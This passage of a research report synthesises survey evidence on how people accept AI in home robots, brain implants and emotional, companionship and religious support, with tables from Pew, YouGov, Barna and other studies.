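| Remotely operated, data stored at home | 13.5% | 66% | 10% | 52% |
| Remotely operated, data stored in the cloud | 6.5% | 61% | 4.5% | 42% |

Between 31 and 72 people left each question blank, and these percentages count them as allowing nothing. Even so, most people will let a robot listen while they talk to it, but few will let it listen or watch all the time.

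This seems inconsistent with the popularity of the fall alert, since a robot that records only when in use would miss a fall by a parent who wasn't interacting with it. People may accept constant monitoring for a good purpose, but the question about recording didn't mention one. They may also be more comfortable with monitoring a parent than with being monitored themselves, and nobody asked the parents for their views.

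More surprisingly, having a remote human operator made the robot less welcome in the home and made people less willing to let it record. In medicine, people accept AI more readily when a human is involved. The difference is probably that a doctor is there to help the patient, while an operator is a stranger who can see into the house.

The Norwegian-American company 1X sells a humanoid robot, NEO, for about $20,000, and an operator in a virtual reality headset controls it, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine Компьютерра. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reports that customers can also subscribe for $499 a month, that 1X planned to put the first robots in American homes at the end of 2026, and that the use of operators raises doubts about privacy. According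 to Vargas's *Home robots can already walk* (2026), NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force, but the robot still needs to work reliably on its own before it can handle everyday chores.

People want a robot that cleans the bathroom by itself, but the one they can buy still needs an operator. The operator has to see the bathroom to clean it, perhaps while the owner is out, and the survey's two options, "always" and "in use", don't cover that case well. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a NEO head without a body that would sit on a mantelpiece and control devices around the home. Comparing how people react to the head and to the whole robot would be a good test of how much the body matters.

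Few people have lived with a humanoid, so the evidence from owners is about simpler machines. Ray and colleagues cite research in which robot vacuum cleaners cut the time people spent cleaning, and men and children began to help. euRobotics' *Eurobarometer survey on Autonomous Systems published by the EC* (2015) reports that one in seven Europeans in the 2014 Eurobarometer used robots at home or at work. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* reports that 82% of people with experience of robots had a positive view of them, compared with 60% of those without, and that 29% would buy one, compared with 7%. euRobotics, which represents the robotics field, puts the share of users willing to buy one at nine in ten. As with other uses of AI, these figures don't show that experience changes people's views.

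### Touch, vulnerability, cameras or human company

Touch explains little of people's reluctance to have robots provide care. Surgery is far more invasive than washing or dressing, yet Europeans were about as comfortable with a robot surgeon as with a robot that cares for elderly people. When Mathur and colleagues asked an open question about concerns, only four of the 200 participants mentioned discomfort with robots' bodies or physical malfunctions. But most of those participants knew only chatbots, and none of these surveys compared a robot that touches people with one that doesn't.

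A person's vulnerability seems to matter more when that person is a child. Americans rated robot childcare well below robot care for an elderly parent, and making baby cereal ranked near the bottom of the BEHAVIOR-1K list. Vulnerability can't be the whole explanation, since people welcomed the fall alert.

Unease about cameras may explain why someone who wants a clean bathroom still wouldn't buy a robot to clean it. It can't explain why people want a robot to clean the bathroom but not to mind a child, because a robot needs to see for both jobs.

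The evidence best fits the explanation that people want care to come from a person. Britons' main worry about robotic care assistants was the loss of human interaction, which also tied with data privacy as the most common concern in Mathur and colleagues' study, at 16.5% each. Wanting a human carer would also explain why far more Europeans objected to robots in care than in health care, since people expect company from a carer but mainly skill from a surgeon.

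Most of this evidence, however, comes from people who don't need care. Only 5.7% of the BEHAVIOR-1K respondents reported a disability. Somebody who needs help using the toilet might rather get it from a machine than from a daughter or a stranger. Embarrassed customers similarly preferred a chatbot to a shop assistant, although robots in shops had no such advantage.

The Eurobarometer question about elderly people combined "services and companionship", and asking about them separately would help show what people object to. Researchers could describe one robot that lifts a parent out of bed while a nurse chats with them, and another that chats while the nurse does the lifting. People should prefer the robot that only talks if touch is the problem, and the robot that only lifts if they want human company.

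## Brain implants and brain-reading devices

Unlike a home robot, a brain implant goes inside the body, and it responds to what its user intends rather than what they say or do. If people accept AI less as it gets closer to body and mind, brain implants should be among the uses they like least. Americans dislike them as a way for healthy people to think faster, but about three in four favour them for helping paralysed people move.

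### How the devices work

When a person with a spinal cord injury tries to move a hand, the neurons that control the hand usually still fire, but their signals no longer reach the muscles. A brain-computer interface records this activity, and software works out which movement the person intended. The system can then move a cursor, type a letter or close a robotic glove.

The devices differ mainly in where the electrodes sit. An electroencephalography (EEG) cap records from the scalp, which requires no surgery but gives a blurred signal. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) describes closer-placed implants that penetrate the brain tissue, lie on the brain's surface or sit inside a vein. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, uses a robot to insert flexible threads into the tissue. Synchron's Stentrode lies in a large vein near the area that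 controls movement. Doctors insert it through the blood vessels, which avoids opening the skull, according to the clinical review *Brain-computer interface*.

Some implants also send signals into the brain, for instance to give a paralysed person a sense of touch.

### Approvals and trials in late 2026

China was the first country to approve an implanted brain interface for commercial use. Its regulator registered NEO, made by Neuracle and unrelated to the home robot of the same name, on 13 March 2026. China Economic Net's *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026) reports that the first commercial implant went to a patient in Shanghai on 13 July, ten years after a car accident had impaired the use of one hand. NEO is the size of a coin, lies on the brain's outer membrane and controls a robotic glove. The approval covers only people with spinal cord injuries who still have some use of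 their upper arms, according to Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use*. The trial was small, with 32 cases according to *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) from Fudan University, one of the institutions that led it.

In the United States, Neuralink's implant is still experimental. The company announced in November 2026 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that Neuralink has worked with more than 30 participants and that people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be able to join the trial. The company didn't say how many people the trial will include or how long it will last. In 2025,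 the FDA cleared a cortical interface from another company, Precision Neuroscience, according to the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*.

Few people have had an implanted brain-computer interface. One count that Xing and colleagues cite found 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and a review with broader criteria found 214. Nearly everyone who answers a survey about brain implants therefore knows of them only from the news, if at all.

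### Chips, gene editing and exoskeletons

The fullest survey of opinion is still Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, conducted in November 2021 and published in March 2022. Its main questions were about surgically implanted chips that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Of the Americans who answered, 78% would not want such a chip and 20% would. On widespread use, 56% thought it would be a bad idea for society, 13% thought it would be a good idea, and 31% weren't sure.

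Many people seem to like the idea of thinking faster but dislike the brain chip that would make it possible. When Pew described the ability without saying how people would get it, 47% were at least somewhat excited about it, about as many as were excited about greatly increased physical strength (44%). This question isn't strictly comparable to the one about the chip, because it's easier to be excited about an idea than to want an operation.

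In the same survey, Pew also asked about gene editing that would greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease and about exoskeletons, powered wearable frames that would use AI to help manual workers lift heavy loads.

| | Brain chip for faster thinking | Gene editing for babies | AI exoskeleton for manual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No different from other ways humans try to better themselves | 35% | 46% | 62% |
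| Widespread use would improve things | 24% (people's decisions) | 39% (quality of life) | 32% (working conditions) |
| Favour the technology for treatment or disability | 77% | 71% | 79% |

Support for using the three technologies to treat illness or help with a disability is nearly the same, even though the exoskeleton can be taken off, the chip stays in the brain and gene editing changes every cell. Support differs much more in the first row, which covers the uses Pew presented as enhancement. The order of support there only partly fits the acceptance gradient, because gene editing arguably goes deeper into the body than a chip does and still had more support. Its purpose was also more appealing, since preventing disease is close to treating it.

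Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the low support for brain chips. People who had heard at least a little about AI exoskeletons were more likely to think them good for society than bad (48% to 23%), while those who had heard nothing were split. Among people who had heard of brain chips, 55% still thought them a bad idea and 19% a good one.

### Therapy, enhancement and need

Pew also asked about other purposes for brain chips. Most respondents favoured using them to help paralysed people move (77%, with 8% against) and to treat age-related mental decline (64%). Fewer favoured chips that translate thoughts into text (32%, with 34% against) or let people search the internet by thinking (25%, with 42% against).

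The result for text is odd, because turning thoughts into text is now one of the main uses of implants for patients who can't speak or type. Neuralink's first participant with ALS uses his implant to type. Pew's question didn't mention patients, so many respondents probably imagined healthy people dictating messages with their minds. Whether the same technology counts as therapy depends on who uses it.

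Sattler and Pietralla measured the effect of purpose in two experiments, one on brain stimulation devices (1,090 Germans) and one on brain-computer interfaces (1,089). Each respondent read one description. The two-point drop from treatment to enhancement, described earlier, is a Cohen's d of −1.2 to −1.5, many times larger than the average aversion in any of the meta-analyses that compared AI with humans. Purpose made much less difference in Immordino and colleagues' study, so how much a person needs the device may matter more than whether it is for therapy or enhancement.

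*Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces* (El-Osta, Al Ammouri et al., 2025) surveyed 806 UK adults, most of them recruited through Prolific. It asked which kind of device they would personally consider for each condition on a list, so the answers can be compared across different levels of need. Respondents could tick both an implant and a worn device. The paper reports percentages of all ticks, but the table below divides the ticks by the number of respondents, which is easier to interpret.

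| Reason for the device | Would consider an implant | Would consider a worn device | Would consider neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete paralysis | 78% | 51% | 8% |
| Parkinson's disease | 65% | 59% | 7% |
| Partial paralysis | 61% | 62% | 8% |
| Dementia | 52% | 64% | 10% |
| Stroke rehabilitation | 41% | 74% | 6% |
| Weakness in arms or legs | 22% | 79% | 12% |
| Better memory, attention and so on | 13% | 48% | 45% |
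| Attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | 12% | 61% | 33% |
| Depression | 11% | 60% | 36% |
| Greater strength or speed | 11% | 38% | 57% |
| Anxiety | 9% | 58% | 39% |

More than three times as many people would consider a brain implant for complete paralysis as for weak limbs. Although depression, anxiety and ADHD are medical conditions, implants for them are no more accepted than implants for enhancement. People seem to weigh how bad life would be without the device and whether something milder would help. Someone with depression can try medication or psychotherapy first, but little else will let a completely paralysed person act on the world.

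Busch and colleagues found the reverse for AI in hospitals, where patients were less willing to have AI involved the more severe the illness was. This may be because a doctor can diagnose cancer without AI, while a person with a paralysed hand usually has no way to move it without an implant.

Respondents to the British survey only had to say whether they would consider a device, which is much less than agreeing to have one. This could be why nearly half would consider a worn device for better memory or attention, while Sattler and Pietralla's respondents rated enhancement poorly.

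### Surgery

The evidence conflicts on how much public acceptance depends on whether a device goes inside the head. In Sattler and Pietralla's experiments it mattered little, with a Cohen's d between −0.1 and −0.2 for implants compared with worn devices. In El-Osta and colleagues' table, five times as many people would consider a worn device for depression as would consider an implant.

The design of the studies probably explains much of this. Each German respondent saw only the implant or only the worn device, while the British respondents saw both and could pick the safer one. Similarly, many hospital patients accepted AI that makes decisions alone until a question also offered a doctor. Implants may therefore lose far more support than the experiments suggest wherever a headband does the same job.

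For the most disabling conditions, however, more British respondents would consider an implant than a worn device. They may have assumed that an implant works better, which is reasonable because electrodes inside the skull get a clearer signal. This result is hard to explain if people object to implants simply because they enter the body.

Most of the reasons people gave for refusing an implant are about danger and money. Of El-Osta and colleagues' respondents, 74% said the risk and complexity of the operation would put them off, 67% named the cost, 64% the operation to remove the implant, and 62% what might happen if it stopped working. (The study's abstract gives 98% for concern about implantation, but that figure covers only people who had already named it as an obstacle.) In Pew's survey, 53% said chips for faster thinking would be more acceptable if no surgery were needed, and 36% said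 it would make no difference.

Real implants have caused harm, but seldom serious harm so far. Xing and colleagues cite the record of BrainGate, a long-running American research programme whose electrodes penetrate the brain. Its 14 participants had 68 harmful events related to the device over 12,203 days, or about two per person per year. Half were irritation and other skin changes where the connector leaves the head, and six of the 68 were serious. Synchron's trial of the device inserted through a vein recorded only mild events in a year, but it had just four participants.

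In Pew's survey, 78% of respondents expected brain chips to come into use before anyone fully understood their health effects, and 83% wanted the chips tested to a higher standard than medical devices.

Devices like the Stentrode are implanted without opening the skull, so they could help to separate fear of brain surgery from dislike of having a machine in the brain. If people rated such a device about the same as an EEG cap, brain surgery would be the main obstacle. Few people know that the option exists. Among the British respondents, 161 had heard of Neuralink, but only seven had heard of Synchron, which makes the Stentrode.

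### Switching it off and taking it out

In Pew's survey, 59% said that chips for faster thinking would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, 31% said it would make no difference, and 9% said it would make the chips less acceptable. Pew asked only whether a switch would make widespread use more acceptable, so even someone who strongly opposes brain chips could say yes. Since 78% would not want a chip, many of the 59% must be in that position. The 59% therefore doesn't show that six in ten Americans would consider such a chip, as Vanian's article on the survey took it to mean.

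Reversibility also can't be the main reason that brain chips are unpopular. Editing an embryo's genes is irreversible, yet far fewer Americans would decline it for their own baby (49%) than would decline a chip for themselves. People do care about permanence, since 48% said gene editing would be more acceptable if it didn't pass to future generations, but the benefit offered seems to matter more.

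Switching off an implant doesn't remove the hardware or undo any change in the brain. Removing the hardware takes a second operation, and surgeons may have to leave parts behind, according to Xing and colleagues. About half of Pew's respondents (51%) thought that unwanted brain changes would happen a lot if chips became common.

Some users also come to depend on an implant. A woman in a Dutch trial in Utrecht used hers at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of them it was her only way to start a conversation. Her use declined after about the sixth year and ended when she could no longer control the device reliably, although nobody found a technical fault. The implant was reversible in the sense that it could be switched off at any time, but the danger for her was losing it.

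### Traits close to the self

In experiments by Riis, Simmons and Goodwin that asked about pills, people were reluctant to change traits central to who they are. What the drug would change about the person can explain this reluctance. Surgery can't, because taking a pill doesn't involve any, and neither can how deep the technology goes, because the body takes in a pill the same way whatever trait it affects.

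The British answers are consistent with this. About one in ten people would consider an implant for depression or anxiety, which would change how they feel. More would consider a worn device for memory and attention (48%) than for strength and speed (38%), so people aren't especially protective of everything mental. The earlier comparison of merging with AI for recovery and for enhancement didn't settle whether people were reluctant to let AI into their thinking. These figures suggest that they aren't, as long as it only improves mental abilities.

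Dementia seems to be an exception, because half of the respondents would consider an implant for it even though the disease affects memory and personality. But here the threat to the self comes from the disease, and an implant might protect against it.

Only a minority of people worry that an implant would change who they are. When El-Osta and colleagues asked what would stop people from getting one, 31% chose a possible change in personality and 25% a possible change in mood, each less than half the share who chose the surgery. People may underreport this fear, though, because surgery is easier to imagine than a change in personality.

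Sattler and Pietralla's experiments also allow a rough comparison between devices that influence the brain and devices that mainly read it. Respondents, who were randomly assigned to one of the two devices, were less willing to use stimulation devices (1.55 on average) than brain-computer interfaces (1.82), and found them slightly less acceptable (1.99 against 2.15). The gap in willingness is statistically significant but small, with a Cohen's d of about 0.2. The interfaces could also control wheelchairs and artificial limbs, so respondents may have preferred them because they seemed more useful.

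How much people need a brain implant seems to matter most to whether they accept it. Most would consider surgery for a serious need, but the operation alone usually deters those with a slight one, and a change to mood or character makes the device even less attractive to them. This ranking is a judgement based on several studies, because no experiment has varied need, surgery, reversibility and the trait affected at the same time.

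### Social pressure and crossing a line

Some objections are about what would happen if brain chips became widespread. Six in ten Americans told Pew that most people would then feel pressure to get one, and 57% expected the gap between higher- and lower-income Americans to grow. In Britain, 40% of respondents in a study by El-Osta and colleagues thought brain-computer interfaces would increase inequality.

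Even more Americans (73%) thought that parents would feel pressure to have their babies' genes edited. Americans thus expected more pressure to use the technology they liked better, which makes sense, because people are less likely to feel left behind when few others want a product. So social pressure doesn't explain why chips are less popular than gene editing. It could still be a good reason to oppose chips, even for someone who would be happy for a few volunteers to have them.

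Pressure at work can also make even an easy off switch useless, because an employee who turns their chip off may fall behind colleagues who work faster with theirs on. Some American states have already banned employers from requiring implants.

Other people think brain chips are wrong in themselves. In Pew's survey, 63% said that using them widely to process information faster would be "meddling with nature" and cross a line, compared with 52% for gene editing. Among highly religious people, 81% said this about chips, but so did half of the least religious, so religion is only part of the explanation. Half of the British respondents, most of whom were not religious, thought it morally wrong to put implants in healthy people, while 18% disagreed.

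In Germany, respondents who were more religious found both kinds of device less acceptable, but they were not reliably less willing to use them. Sattler and Pietralla suggest this may be a double standard. It could also be that people apply one standard to society and another to their own emergencies, or that the effect on willingness was too small to detect.

### Later polls in other countries

In February 2024, shortly after Neuralink announced its first human implant, YouGov asked people in 17 countries and territories whether they would consider having a chip in their brain if one came on the market. Simeon (2024), in *Computer chip technology*, reports that 20% would. The share ranged from 11% in the United States and Britain to 38% in India, and was 35% in Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. More men (25%) than women (15%) would consider it.

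YouGov's report doesn't mention any purpose for the chip, so some respondents may have imagined a cure and others a gadget. The Indian sample was urban and the Indonesian one was online, which may have raised their figures. The American 11% doesn't show a fall from the 20% in Pew's survey, because Pew's question described a specific benefit. But the large differences between countries show that closeness to the brain doesn't determine acceptance by itself, since the chip would be equally close everywhere.

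Evidence from China also suggests moderate acceptance. In *Factors influencing the social acceptance of brain-computer interface technology*, Xia and Yang (2024) analysed face-to-face interviews with 1,923 people, who rated their willingness to adopt the technology, if it were legal and feasible, at 54 out of 100 on average. The interviews took place in eight cities in a single province, Anhui, although Xia and Yang call the sample national. Willingness fell by roughly seven points for every 40 years of age. Age, health, social status and the other characteristics they measured explained only about 5% of the differences in willingness.

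### Patients and the general public

Surveys of the public mostly ask healthy people to imagine being ill. 78% of Britons would consider an implant if they were completely paralysed, but the share among people who are paralysed could be different. Schulz, Lillo-Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding societal challenges*, cite a study in which people with spinal cord injuries were very interested in assistive technology, but fewer than half found invasive devices acceptable.

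The questions differ, and a spinal cord injury doesn't always cause complete paralysis, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But there are plausible reasons for it. Patients know what operations and long hospital stays are like, and many have found ways to live with their injury that healthy people can't easily imagine. They also know the drawbacks of worn devices. Schulz and colleagues mention patients with Parkinson's disease who found such devices uncomfortable or painful, and hard to use.

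Earlier studies of patients suggested that people in worse health are keener on brain-computer interfaces. Xia and Yang expected to find the same, but the people in worse health in their study were slightly less keen. A person who rated their health 20 points higher out of 100 was about two points more willing. Most of the sample was fairly healthy, so the result is weak evidence about people with severe disabilities, for whom the devices are intended.

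Wang and Yin (2026), in *Beyond privacy calculus*, surveyed 337 Chinese adults about wearable brain interfaces for treatment, such as an EEG cap that helps with stroke recovery. About 40% had a relevant diagnosis, such as the after-effects of a stroke, depression or a sleep disorder. Across all respondents, the average intention to use a device was 3.93 out of 5. The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, because respondents came through social media and online health communities and only one was over 60.

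Wang and Yin found that the expected benefit strongly predicted how valuable people thought the device was, while drawbacks such as effort and the risk to privacy had no reliable effect. They suggest that illness makes people less sensitive to drawbacks, but their data give little support for this. The effect of drawbacks just missed the usual threshold for significance, and the researchers found no evidence that people with a diagnosis gave drawbacks less weight than healthy respondents did.

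## AI for emotional support, companionship and faith

Emotional support, companionship and religious advice involve the mind but not the body, so they show how people react when AI gets close to the mind alone. Many Americans don't want AI in these roles, but many others already use it for them.

### Which roles Americans would give AI

In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 US adults how much of a role AI should play in ten areas. Each respondent answered about five of them. The table gives the answers in percent.

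| Area | Big role | Small role | No role at all | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 35 | 39 | 12 | 14 |
| Searching for financial crimes | 35 | 35 | 13 | 16 |
| Searching for fraud in benefits claims | 32 | 38 | 15 | 14 |
| Developing new medicines | 31 | 35 | 18 | 16 |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23 | 38 | 22 | 17 |
| Providing mental health support | 11 | 34 | 36 | 18 |
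| Selecting who should serve on a jury | 5 | 28 | 47 | 19 |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 4 | 23 | 60 | 13 |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 3 | 16 | 66 | 15 |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 3 | 8 | 73 | 16 |

The two least popular roles concern people's inner lives, as the acceptance gradient predicts. But the next least popular, governing the country and selecting jurors, are no closer to body or mind than searching for fraud is. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) describes the popular roles as heavy data analysis, which fits the top five rows better than distance from the mind does.

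Danger explains even less of the order in which people accept uses of AI. A wrongly identified suspect could go to prison, while bad matchmaking usually leads only to an awkward date, yet 61% would give AI at least a small role in finding suspects and only 19% in judging whether two people could fall in love. Some people may doubt that any person or machine can predict love. Lack of education doesn't seem to be the reason, because Kennedy and colleagues found majorities against AI in this role at every level of education. By contrast, support for AI in developing medicines was 52% among people with at most a high school diploma and 85% among those with a postgraduate degree.

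Mental health support is in the middle of the table. More people want AI to play some part in it (46%, before rounding) than none (36%), so closeness to the mind doesn't rule a use out. But few people want AI to have a big role, and a "small role" could mean anything from booking appointments to holding the conversation. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of everyday tasks people might hand over to AI, participants trusted AI least with mental health and emotional support. They were also reluctant to automate physical health and professional tasks, and keener to automate travel and communication.

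### Mental health support in 35 countries

Acceptance looks higher in *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30,994 adults in 35 countries. On average, 60.6% would use AI for mental health support. Bournemouth University, which led the study, puts the British figure at 41%, and its press release describes respondents as happy to use ChatGPT for support.

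Respondents said only whether they themselves would use a service such as a chatbot to "talk through a minor mental health challenge". Pew's question was not limited to minor problems, and it concerned what AI should do for people in general. Someone might be willing to tell a chatbot about a stressful week and still not want AI to treat depression.

The answer options also differed. Yankouskaya and colleagues offered four degrees of agreement and disagreement, with no "unsure" option, and counted everyone who agreed at least somewhat. In Pew's survey, 18% of Americans were unsure, and 56% of the rest wanted at least a small role for AI, close to the 35-country average.

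Willingness varied even more between countries, from 33.0% in the most reluctant to 85.9% in the most willing. The average gives every country equal weight, whatever its population. Egypt was among the most willing countries across the four roles, and France among the least. After adjustment for gender, mood, optimism and trust in online information, the highest and lowest countries were still almost 30 points apart. The researchers suggest that trust in institutions, scarce services and the stigma of seeking help could explain the gap, but they didn't test any of these.

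The sample probably raised the figures too. Everyone in it used the internet, and the researchers warn that online surveys include too many urban and educated people. Pew, by contrast, recruits its panel by random selection from postal addresses and interviews some people by phone. The answers also date from July and August 2023, when chatbots were much newer to most people.

Of these explanations, the difference between countries is probably the most important, since the British figure (41%) is lower than the American one (46%) even though the British question was milder. This also fits the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, in which Britons were more worried than hopeful about mental health chatbots.

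Companion was the most popular of the four AI roles in the same study (75.7%), ahead of mental health adviser, children's teacher (49.8%) and doctor (45.3%). This seems to contradict the gradient, but the survey item described an AI companion that would "support me in day-to-day tasks", which many people would take to mean an assistant. Bournemouth's press release, however, describes the role as "a companion and a friend". Answers from lonelier and less lonely respondents differed by only 0.2 percentage points. If people had understood the question to be about friendship, loneliness should have mattered more.

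Trust in online information mattered far more than mood. The predicted share who would talk to AI about a minor problem was 57% among people with low trust and 77% among people with high trust. Women were less willing than men in all four roles.

### Religious advice

Advising people about God got the least support of Pew's ten roles for AI, although it carries no obvious physical danger. Yet Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), a survey of 1,514 US adults, found 30% agreed that spiritual advice from AI is just as trustworthy as a pastor's. Someone who trusts neither could agree with that, and someone who trusts both might still think AI shouldn't give spiritual advice. But distrust of pastors can't be the whole explanation, because 34% of practising Christians also agreed.

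Barna also found that 61% of practising Christians would trust AI's advice on their own financial stability, 56% on their mental and physical well-being and 48% on their spiritual growth. This 13-point gap is much smaller than the 63-point gap between weather forecasting and faith in Pew's survey. People seem to draw a sharper line when judging what AI should do for everyone than when considering what they would trust it with themselves.

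People often trust AI and worry about it at the same time. Among the practising Christians, 83% were concerned that AI would misinterpret scripture, so at least three in ten must both have that concern and be ready to trust AI with their spiritual growth.

Pastors are much warier. Only 12% of the Protestant pastors in Barna's study would trust AI with spiritual growth. But Lifeway Research (2026) found that 42% of 1,003 Protestant pastors use AI for ministry. Of the concerns Lifeway listed, pastors most often chose the need to check AI's text for errors (84%), while 55% chose the objection that God has always spoken through people and AI isn't a person. Better AI could remove the worry about errors, but not the objection that AI isn't a person.

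Churchgoers are split over pastors using AI to help prepare sermons, with 44% approving and 43% against, according to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity*. Pew found far less support for AI as a religious adviser. The pattern is similar in medicine, where people accept AI more readily if a doctor stays in charge.

### What people already use chatbots for

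YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) shows what Americans use AI for and what they would refuse to use it for. In April 2026, about 700 people answered questions about each of 23 tasks, and all 1,082 respondents answered a separate question about therapy. The table shows some of the results.

| Use of AI | Have done it | Would consider it | Would not consider it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the answer to a question | 60% | 14% | 20% |
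| Getting health advice | 30% | 22% | 42% |
| Getting advice on a personal matter | 25% | 19% | 50% |
| Writing an email to someone | 20% | 23% | 52% |
| Conversation for companionship | 14% | 14% | 69% |
| Help with coding | 11% | 25% | 52% |
| Therapy | 6% | 17% | 72% |

The 25% who have asked AI about a personal matter and the 50% who would never consider it are different people, so these figures aren't evidence of people violating their own principles. The 50% isn't unusual either, since about as many people refuse to let AI write an email or help with code, although some of those who ruled out coding probably don't code.

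More people ruled out AI for companionship than for any of the other 22 tasks. Therapy fared slightly worse, and 66% would be uncomfortable with an AI therapist on a phone app instead of an in-person visit. Half of Americans would rule out advice from AI, but about seven in ten would rule out AI that takes the place of a friend or therapist. Reluctance therefore seems to depend more on whether AI replaces a person than on whether the subject is private. The same distinction appeared with home robots.

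Estimates of how many people use AI for emotional support depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. In YouGov's survey, 6% of respondents had used AI for therapy. But OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports that 53.6% of 507 adults in a George Mason University survey used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. The samples differ, but not by enough to explain a ninefold gap. Someone who asks a chatbot how to calm down before an exam is managing stress but is unlikely to call it therapy.

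*Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?*, an Australian study, cites a survey of 1,058 American adolescents and young adults in which 13% had asked AI for mental health advice, two-thirds of them monthly. It also cites a sample of 107 Australian adults, 28% of whom had asked AI for such advice. Nearly half of those Australian users called the AI a "personal therapist". Sentio University's *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* reports that 48.7% of respondents used AI for mental health support, but it surveyed only AI users who reported mental health challenges.

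Developers' figures don't depend on what people admit in surveys. OpenAI's data suggest that 1.2 million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that involve suicidal thoughts, though many of them may have opened it for another reason. The Australian study also cites these data.

Companionship is just as hard to measure. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of US adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots. These range from asking for advice about life decisions to acting out romantic situations. A third of these people, or about 9% of internet users, see the chatbot as a friend. Only 1% of YouGov's respondents said they had already formed a deep emotional bond with a companion chatbot. YouGov also did the interviews for Elon's survey, about six weeks later, so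 the gap probably comes mostly from the different questions. Many people may call a chatbot a friend without claiming a deep bond.

Teenagers use AI companions more. Dexerto's *One-third of teens use AI for “friendship” and “romantic conversations”* reports on a Common Sense Media survey of over 1,000 American teenagers, in which more than 70% had used companions such as Character.AI or Replika and half used them regularly. Character.AI has faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its companions.

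### Finding out that it came from AI

People may value help less once they know it came from a machine. Pew's 2025 survey included six imagined situations in which someone liked or benefited from something and later learned that AI was involved. Because the person was already satisfied, low quality can't explain a drop in opinion.

| Discovery | Would think worse of it | No change | Would think better of it |
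|---|---|---|---|
| A political candidate used AI to write a speech | 71% | 25% | 3% |
| AI wrote a news article | 56% | 36% | 7% |
| AI made a painting | 49% | 48% | 3% |
| AI recommended a doctor's promising treatment | 45% | 41% | 13% |
| A helpful customer service agent was a chatbot | 41% | 53% | 6% |
| AI created a song | 38% | 58% | 3% |

The medical treatment, the only item that affects the body, is in the middle. The speech lost the most, probably because listeners want to know what the candidate thinks, and a speech written by AI is poor evidence of that. Comfort from a friend may work the same way, since much of its value is that the friend cared enough to offer it. If so, people would value emotional support much less after learning that it came from AI, and help with a billing problem only a little less.

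Pew didn't ask about emotional support, and people's guesses about their own reactions may be wrong. The situations it described also involve a surprise, so some respondents may have been reacting to feeling deceived. People who open a chatbot for comfort know from the start that it is a machine, and people who would mind that probably don't begin.

### How use spreads while disapproval lasts

The share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years, but only 16% think AI will benefit society, according to Pew surveys reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Rainie and Anderson (2026) found in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week and 69% expected AI to weaken bonds between people, so at least a third must belong to both groups.

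Someone can expect harm from everyone using chatbots and still find one useful on a bad night without being inconsistent, because one person's conversations have almost no effect on society. Young adults, for example, interact with AI more often than older people do, but they are also the most likely to think it will be bad for society and for themselves, as McClain (2026) found in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*.

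People also judge chatbots more favorably from their own experience than when asked about other users. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 39% of Americans thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% thought they do more to help. For stress, the split was 29% to 22%, with about three in ten unsure, according to *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them* (Pew Research Center, 2026). But *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (Verasight, 2026) found that 10% of people said chatbots had eased their own loneliness and 5% said chatbots had made it worse. Among the 60% who had used one, three-quarters noticed no change. King's College London found a similar gap between users and the public in opinions of chatbots and physical health.

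Privacy weakens disapproval further, because friends and relatives can't disapprove of something they don't see. Researchers at Bournemouth University think people like chatbots partly because the conversation feels private and the chatbot doesn't judge them. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* estimates that 10% to 15% of young American adults with a partner regularly interact with an AI romantic companion, typically without the partner's knowledge. These users have a reason to keep quiet, since romance with AI was among the lowest-rated of the hundred uses in Eriksson and colleagues' survey.

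YouGov's figures may also be a sign that some people don't tell others they use AI for therapy. If 6% of adults have used it this way, someone who knew the habits of just ten randomly chosen adults would have a 46% chance of knowing at least one user, yet only 7% of respondents said they knew one. This evidence is weak, because users may cluster in the same circles and people don't talk much about human therapy either. Still, it suggests that people who disapprove of AI therapy may rarely find out that someone they know relies on it.

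Price and availability matter too, because the alternative, as with health advice, is often no help at all. Many chatbots are free and answer at any hour. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people who expected to save money were keener to automate tasks. Yankouskaya suggests that long waits for mental health services may explain why so many Britons would turn to AI. Waiting times can't explain much of the difference between countries, since Britain's figure is well below the average, but they could still matter to people who are waiting.

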